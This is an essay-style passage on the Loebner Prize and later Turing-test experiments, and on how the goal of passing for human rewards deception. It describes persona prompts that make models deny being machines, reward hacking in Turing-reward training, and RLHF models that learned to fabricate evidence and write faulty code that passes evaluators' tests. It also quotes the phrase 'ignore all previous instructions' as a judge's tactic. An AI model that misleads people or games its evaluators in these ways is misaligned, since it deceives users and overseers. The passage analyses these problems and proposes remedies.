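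Dennett told Shieber that the contest would reveal little about artificial intelligence for a long time but might yield "some non-negligible things about social psychology". Shieber was unpersuaded, because nobody had designed the event as a controlled experiment and psychologists already had a large literature on how people behave when they talk through computers. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), Dennett called the contest a "dumbed down version" of Turing's test but credited it with bringing unexpected observations to light. The judges' mistakes about Clay, which few people would have predicted, are a fair example.

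Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to end the contest rather than repair it. In 1995 he noticed a rule that the prize could be revoked if anyone used its name without permission. He publicly offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize" and spare everyone an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Loebner reasoned that the contest would end only when a program won the gold medal, so Minsky would owe the $100 to that program's author. He issued a press release naming Minsky as a co-sponsor.

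Hutchens agreed with Shieber and said so while competing. He wrote that the contest was "doomed to failure", would never attract a serious entry and was effectively an annual media demonstration. He also complained that requiring entries to handle sound and images had put the grand prize out of reach and removed the main reason to enter. But he respected Loebner, enjoyed the challenge and thought the contest might lead to a few improvements in how people query databases. His win with HeX supports the critics more strongly than his opinion does, because he had said that a month of "glorious hacks" could win.

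### Did changing the rules help?

Shieber had predicted that changing the rules would not help. The organisers changed them many times over the next twenty-five years, but the judges and hosts often changed too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one rule change. These changes also undermined Loebner's hope that the contest would measure progress in the field.

The best-known change came in 1995, when judges could for the first time talk about anything and ask trick questions. In *Letters*, Loebner (2003) called the old restriction a "horrible rule". Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. Some of this was probably due to the judges, who all worked in the computer industry that year. The annual prize still went to the program that seemed most human, and Weintraub's PC Therapist won again. The change may even have helped PC Therapist, because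 open conversation took away the advantage of Whalen's TIPS. TIPS answered questions on a set subject, which is closer to a useful task than whimsy is.

A.L.I.C.E. won the 2000 contest at Dartmouth even though it picked its replies from a very long list of prepared answers and remembered nothing from one exchange to the next. The judges rated programs for "responsiveness" as well as human quality, The Dartmouth reported, and one might expect the responsiveness rating to count against evasion.

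From 2004 each judge compared one program with one human, as in the usual version of Turing's test. Loebner described this change in a letter that Eric Cohen printed in *A Note to Our Readers*, along with a second rule introduced at the same time. In 2004 and 2005 every party had to begin with the words "Hello, my name is [X] and I am the human," because Loebner wanted to focus everyone on the point of the exercise. The rule forced each program to open with a lie, so an entrant could not choose, as Elbot's author did in 2008, to enter a character that joked about being a robot.

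The judges still became harder to impress. They divided 100 points between a program and a human, and the highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006, according to Huma Shah (2009), who helped organise the 2006 contest. She reports that people blamed the low scores on the switch from the five-minute, one-to-one conversations of 2003 to comparing pairs. That can't explain the fall after 2004, because the contests from 2004 to 2006 all used pairs. But there were only a handful of judges each year, so one generous judge could account for much of the difference.

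Longer conversations did more to expose the programs, because a stock of jokes and evasions eventually runs out. In 2008, when judges had five minutes to talk to both a program and a human, Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges. From 2010 they had 25 minutes. Suzette fooled one judge that year, and no program fooled anyone in 2011. But Suzette still won the 2010 prize and Rosette the 2011 prize, so anyone who wanted the annual award had as much reason as before to outdo the other programs at seeming human.

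Loebner also tried asking the programs sensible questions before the contest. In 2007 he asked simple ones, such as what a hammer is for, whether a train or a plane is faster, and what the user had said earlier. A program could qualify without answering them intelligently, but Embar did not want a chatbot made only of patterns and stored responses. He recalls in *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections*, on the Chip Vivant site, that he used the questions to decide what his program needed to be able to do. This is the best evidence against Shieber's view that new rules could not help, though it comes from one entrant. In 2018 the organisers scored the answers to their selection questions for good sense, so witty evasions scored lower at that stage, but the judges in the final were still trying to identify the human.

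The contest kept rewarding programs for faking human typing after most of its other faults were gone. Except in the 2008 final, it showed messages character by character until 2017. The switch to whole messages removed most of that reward, but Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won in 2017 and 2018, as it had in 2016, so its advantage over the other programs did not depend on the judges watching it type.

Only the 2019 format, in which the public knew that every contestant was a chatbot, removed the reward for deception altogether. A program could still benefit from a likeable character or a good joke, but not from convincing anyone it was a person. Mitsuku won again, as both the most humanlike chatbot and the best overall.

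## When does the goal of passing for human reward deception?

Suppose a program's score is the share of judges who call it human. If a judge asks whether it is a computer and it says yes, it scores nothing for that conversation. If it denies it or makes a joke like Elbot's, it could still persuade the judge. Other true signs of a machine, such as a perfect sum or an instant reply, also hurt its score. A programmer who keeps whatever raises the score will therefore produce a program that hides what it is, even without intending to deceive anyone.

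### What a typing error is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much typing errors can help a program pass for human. Suppose a judge has 100 chats with humans, 60 of which contain typing errors, and 100 with programs, 10 of which do. With nothing else to go on, the judge should put the chance of a human at 86 per cent after seeing an error (60 of 70 chats) and at 31 per cent otherwise (40 of 130). A programmer can therefore raise the judge's estimate from 31 to 86 per cent by adding an error, without improving the program's conversation.

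Competitors will copy the trick. Once programs make errors in 60 per cent of their chats, as humans do, errors no longer help the judge, who should put the chance of a human at 50 per cent either way. If programmers overdo it, with errors in 90 per cent of chats, clean spelling becomes the sign of a human. A judge who still takes errors as the sign of a human and clean spelling as the sign of a program will then do worse than chance, and be right only 35 per cent of the time.

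### Persona prompts

The Loebner contests had too few judges to measure effects like these. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had several hundred. They released their first results in 2025. They recruited 126 students from the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants took turns as judges and confederates. A judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a confederate and a program on a split screen, and then had to pick the human.

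Most of the programs were large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write replies. In the plain version of the test, Jones and Bergen instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some useful facts, such as recent news. In the other version, they added a persona prompt instructing the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* quotes part of the prompt, including "your spelling isn't great". Jones and Bergen also told the model to type mostly in lowercase and avoid full sentences when a word or two would do.

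Jones and Bergen briefly delayed every reply from a program, basing the delay on the lengths of the judge's message and the reply. Hutchens had given HeX pauses and typing errors thirty years earlier, and Turing had suggested deliberate mistakes before that.

The table gives each program's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50 per cent.

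| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from bad spelling, because the prompt also changed the character's age, manner and reply length.

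Style was the most common kind of reason judges gave for their verdicts, at 27 per cent, and some mentioned a typo. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and asked outright whether the other party was human in 19 per cent. Given the model's instructions, its only useful answer to that question was yes. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did this, and those few may have been better judges anyway. The 1991 Loebner rules had forbidden nonsense, among other methods.

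Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new online participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The fall from GPT-4.5's 73 per cent could be due to the change of model. LLaMa is a better guide to the effect of time, since it had won 65 per cent of its five-minute games against online participants. The extra ten minutes probably helped the judges a little, but they still did no better than chance.

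Shieber's complaint about tricks seems to apply here too, since asking a program to spell badly exploits what judges expect of a person. Jones and Bergen answer that each win is over a real person. A judge who accepts anything as human gives the machine no advantage, because the competing person benefits just as much. ELIZA's low score also shows that the judges could recognise a weak program.

This deals with gullible judges, but a program can still win by deception. If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, it would have won half its games. It won 73 per cent, so judges could detect a difference but usually mistook the model for the human. The model fitted their idea of a human better than the humans did, much like the invented programs that made too many typing errors.

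### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail in Finland because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned the model and another participant for as long as they liked. Their final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided.

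Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona prompt for this test. They gave it the description of the experiment that participants received and asked what instructions would make a model convincing. Bergen had remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The Finnish result suggests that at least one newer model can do both. But 36 games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the judges, and the researchers also had the model match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

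Judges explained their choice after each question, and their explanations include a real counterpart to the typing-error example. In 58 of the 178 rounds, the judge relied mainly on language, such as slang, grammar or typos, and these judgements were wrong significantly more often than right. One judge cited a missing comma and colloquialisms such as "gonna". Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models.

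Speech was harder to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken Turing test in which human judges were right 73 per cent of the time.

### Copying people, fooling a judge, pleasing a rater

In all these tests, the deception came from instructions. Developers can also build it in through training, depending on what they reward. Language models first learn to copy human text. Developers then often train them further to win raters' approval, and a few have started to reward models for being taken for human. Each of these three kinds of training favors false statements under different conditions.

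A model trained to copy human text is rewarded for giving a false answer that people often write. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such answers imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, and tested the language models of the time on them. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at copying people.

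The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, against 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues had removed some questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so GPT-3 would have done better on an ordinary set. They also distinguished imitative falsehoods, which training rewards, from failures to learn. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, about a tenth of the correct answer, and this was a failure to learn because nothing in its training rewarded the error.

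A program that copies human writing can falsely claim to be human even when no judge is involved. People who are asked in writing whether they are human truthfully say yes, and the program gives the same answer.

When the reward depends on a judge's verdict, a program gets more reward for saying something false whenever the truth would expose it. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way to simulate users for testing AI assistants. The judge, another language model, saw a real person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, the person's own and the trained model's. It then gave a score *s* from 1, if the person's message seemed more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the model's did. The reward was (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6, so scores above 5 brought no extra reward.

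Wang and colleagues capped the reward because, in early trials, the model learned to seem much more human to the judge than the person did. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. With the cap in place, human raters preferred the model's message to the real one 57 per cent of the time in chat and 50 per cent of the time in Reddit discussions. The researchers warn that such a model is well suited to impersonation and fraud, and that it may still learn its judge's weaknesses.

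Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, ran into the same problem with a companion chatbot that they rewarded for sounding human. When they used an existing language model as the judge, the reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange text that the judge accepted. They then trained their own judge. When it learned only from single messages, without the surrounding conversation, the chatbot's replies sounded human but didn't make sense in context, like the replies that had won Loebner contests for PC Therapist.

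An imitation objective can also reward bad work without any false statement. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a robot learning to stack blocks from a human, who succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the human does. Because the human never succeeds slowly, the robot matches the human only when it fails. By several natural measures of similarity, including how hard it is to tell the robot from the human, the robot's best policy is to fail every time, even though the people training it would prefer the slow success.

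These problems depend partly on whom the program imitates. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a test that rewards a weaker model when a stronger model judges that the weaker model's answers came from a model like itself. The tasks have answers that a computer can check. The weaker model has little reason to fake incompetence, though it could still gain by copying the stronger model's mistakes.

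Seeking a rater's approval creates a different incentive from trying to pass for human. A rater who knows that an answer came from a program has no reason to mark it down for saying so. Falsehood is rewarded when the rater cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model to produce answers people approve of. In one task, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other task was programming, and evaluators had ten minutes for each decision.

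Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more correct. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The trained model had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. Wen and colleagues used small models and hurried evaluators, so the effect may differ in size in other systems. But nobody had instructed these models to mislead anyone, whereas Jones and Bergen had told theirs to pose as human.

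### Is it deception if the judge agreed to play?

Judges in a Turing test know that one of the parties is a machine and agree to let it try to fool them. This consent is a good defence of the Loebner contests and of Jones and Bergen's experiment, where nobody was deceived without agreeing to it. It is a weaker defence of a trained model, which can use the same skill on people who have not consented. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and that they seem to be very good at it.

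Playing a role also need not affect how a program behaves elsewhere. The persona prompts partly support this, since GPT-4.5 seemed much less human without the persona. Training is harder to remove than a prompt because it changes the model itself. Wang and colleagues found that their model, trained on open-ended chat, also seemed more human than the alternatives in conversations about practical tasks. Its writing style carried over, but that is no evidence that the model had become less truthful about anything else.

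Another defence is that a perfect imitation of an honest person would be honest. Christiano thought the main attraction of a copying system was that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", though he eventually rejected the idea. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. But a system could be safe in that sense and still lie.

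The defence works for most subjects. A faithful copy of an honest accountant would not falsify accounts, for example. The defence fails when the program talks about itself, because the accountant can truthfully mention having had toast for breakfast and the copy cannot. An honest copy would have to answer as the accountant would if she were a program and knew it. It would then lose the Turing test as soon as a judge asked whether it was human.

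### Rewarding disclosure

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to tell judges from the start what they are talking to, as the Loebner organisers did in 2019. An organiser who wanted to keep the parties hidden could ask judges to rate the quality of the conversation, and give no points whenever a program claimed to be human or dodged a direct question about whether it was. A program would then lose nothing by answering truthfully. Judges would have to ask often and vary the wording, since programmers would prepare for the standard question. The rule would also miss false cues such as typing errors, which may still earn a reply a higher rating from a judge who doesn't know which party is the machine.

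Nobody scores an ordinary online conversation, so other safeguards are needed. Wang and colleagues recommend detectors and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify text as machine-written. Both have the advantage of not depending on truthful answers from the program.

A California statute that took effect in July 2019 makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Bergen told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to get strangers to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. The statute covers the votes and purchases, but not a Turing test, because the program isn't trying to sell anything.
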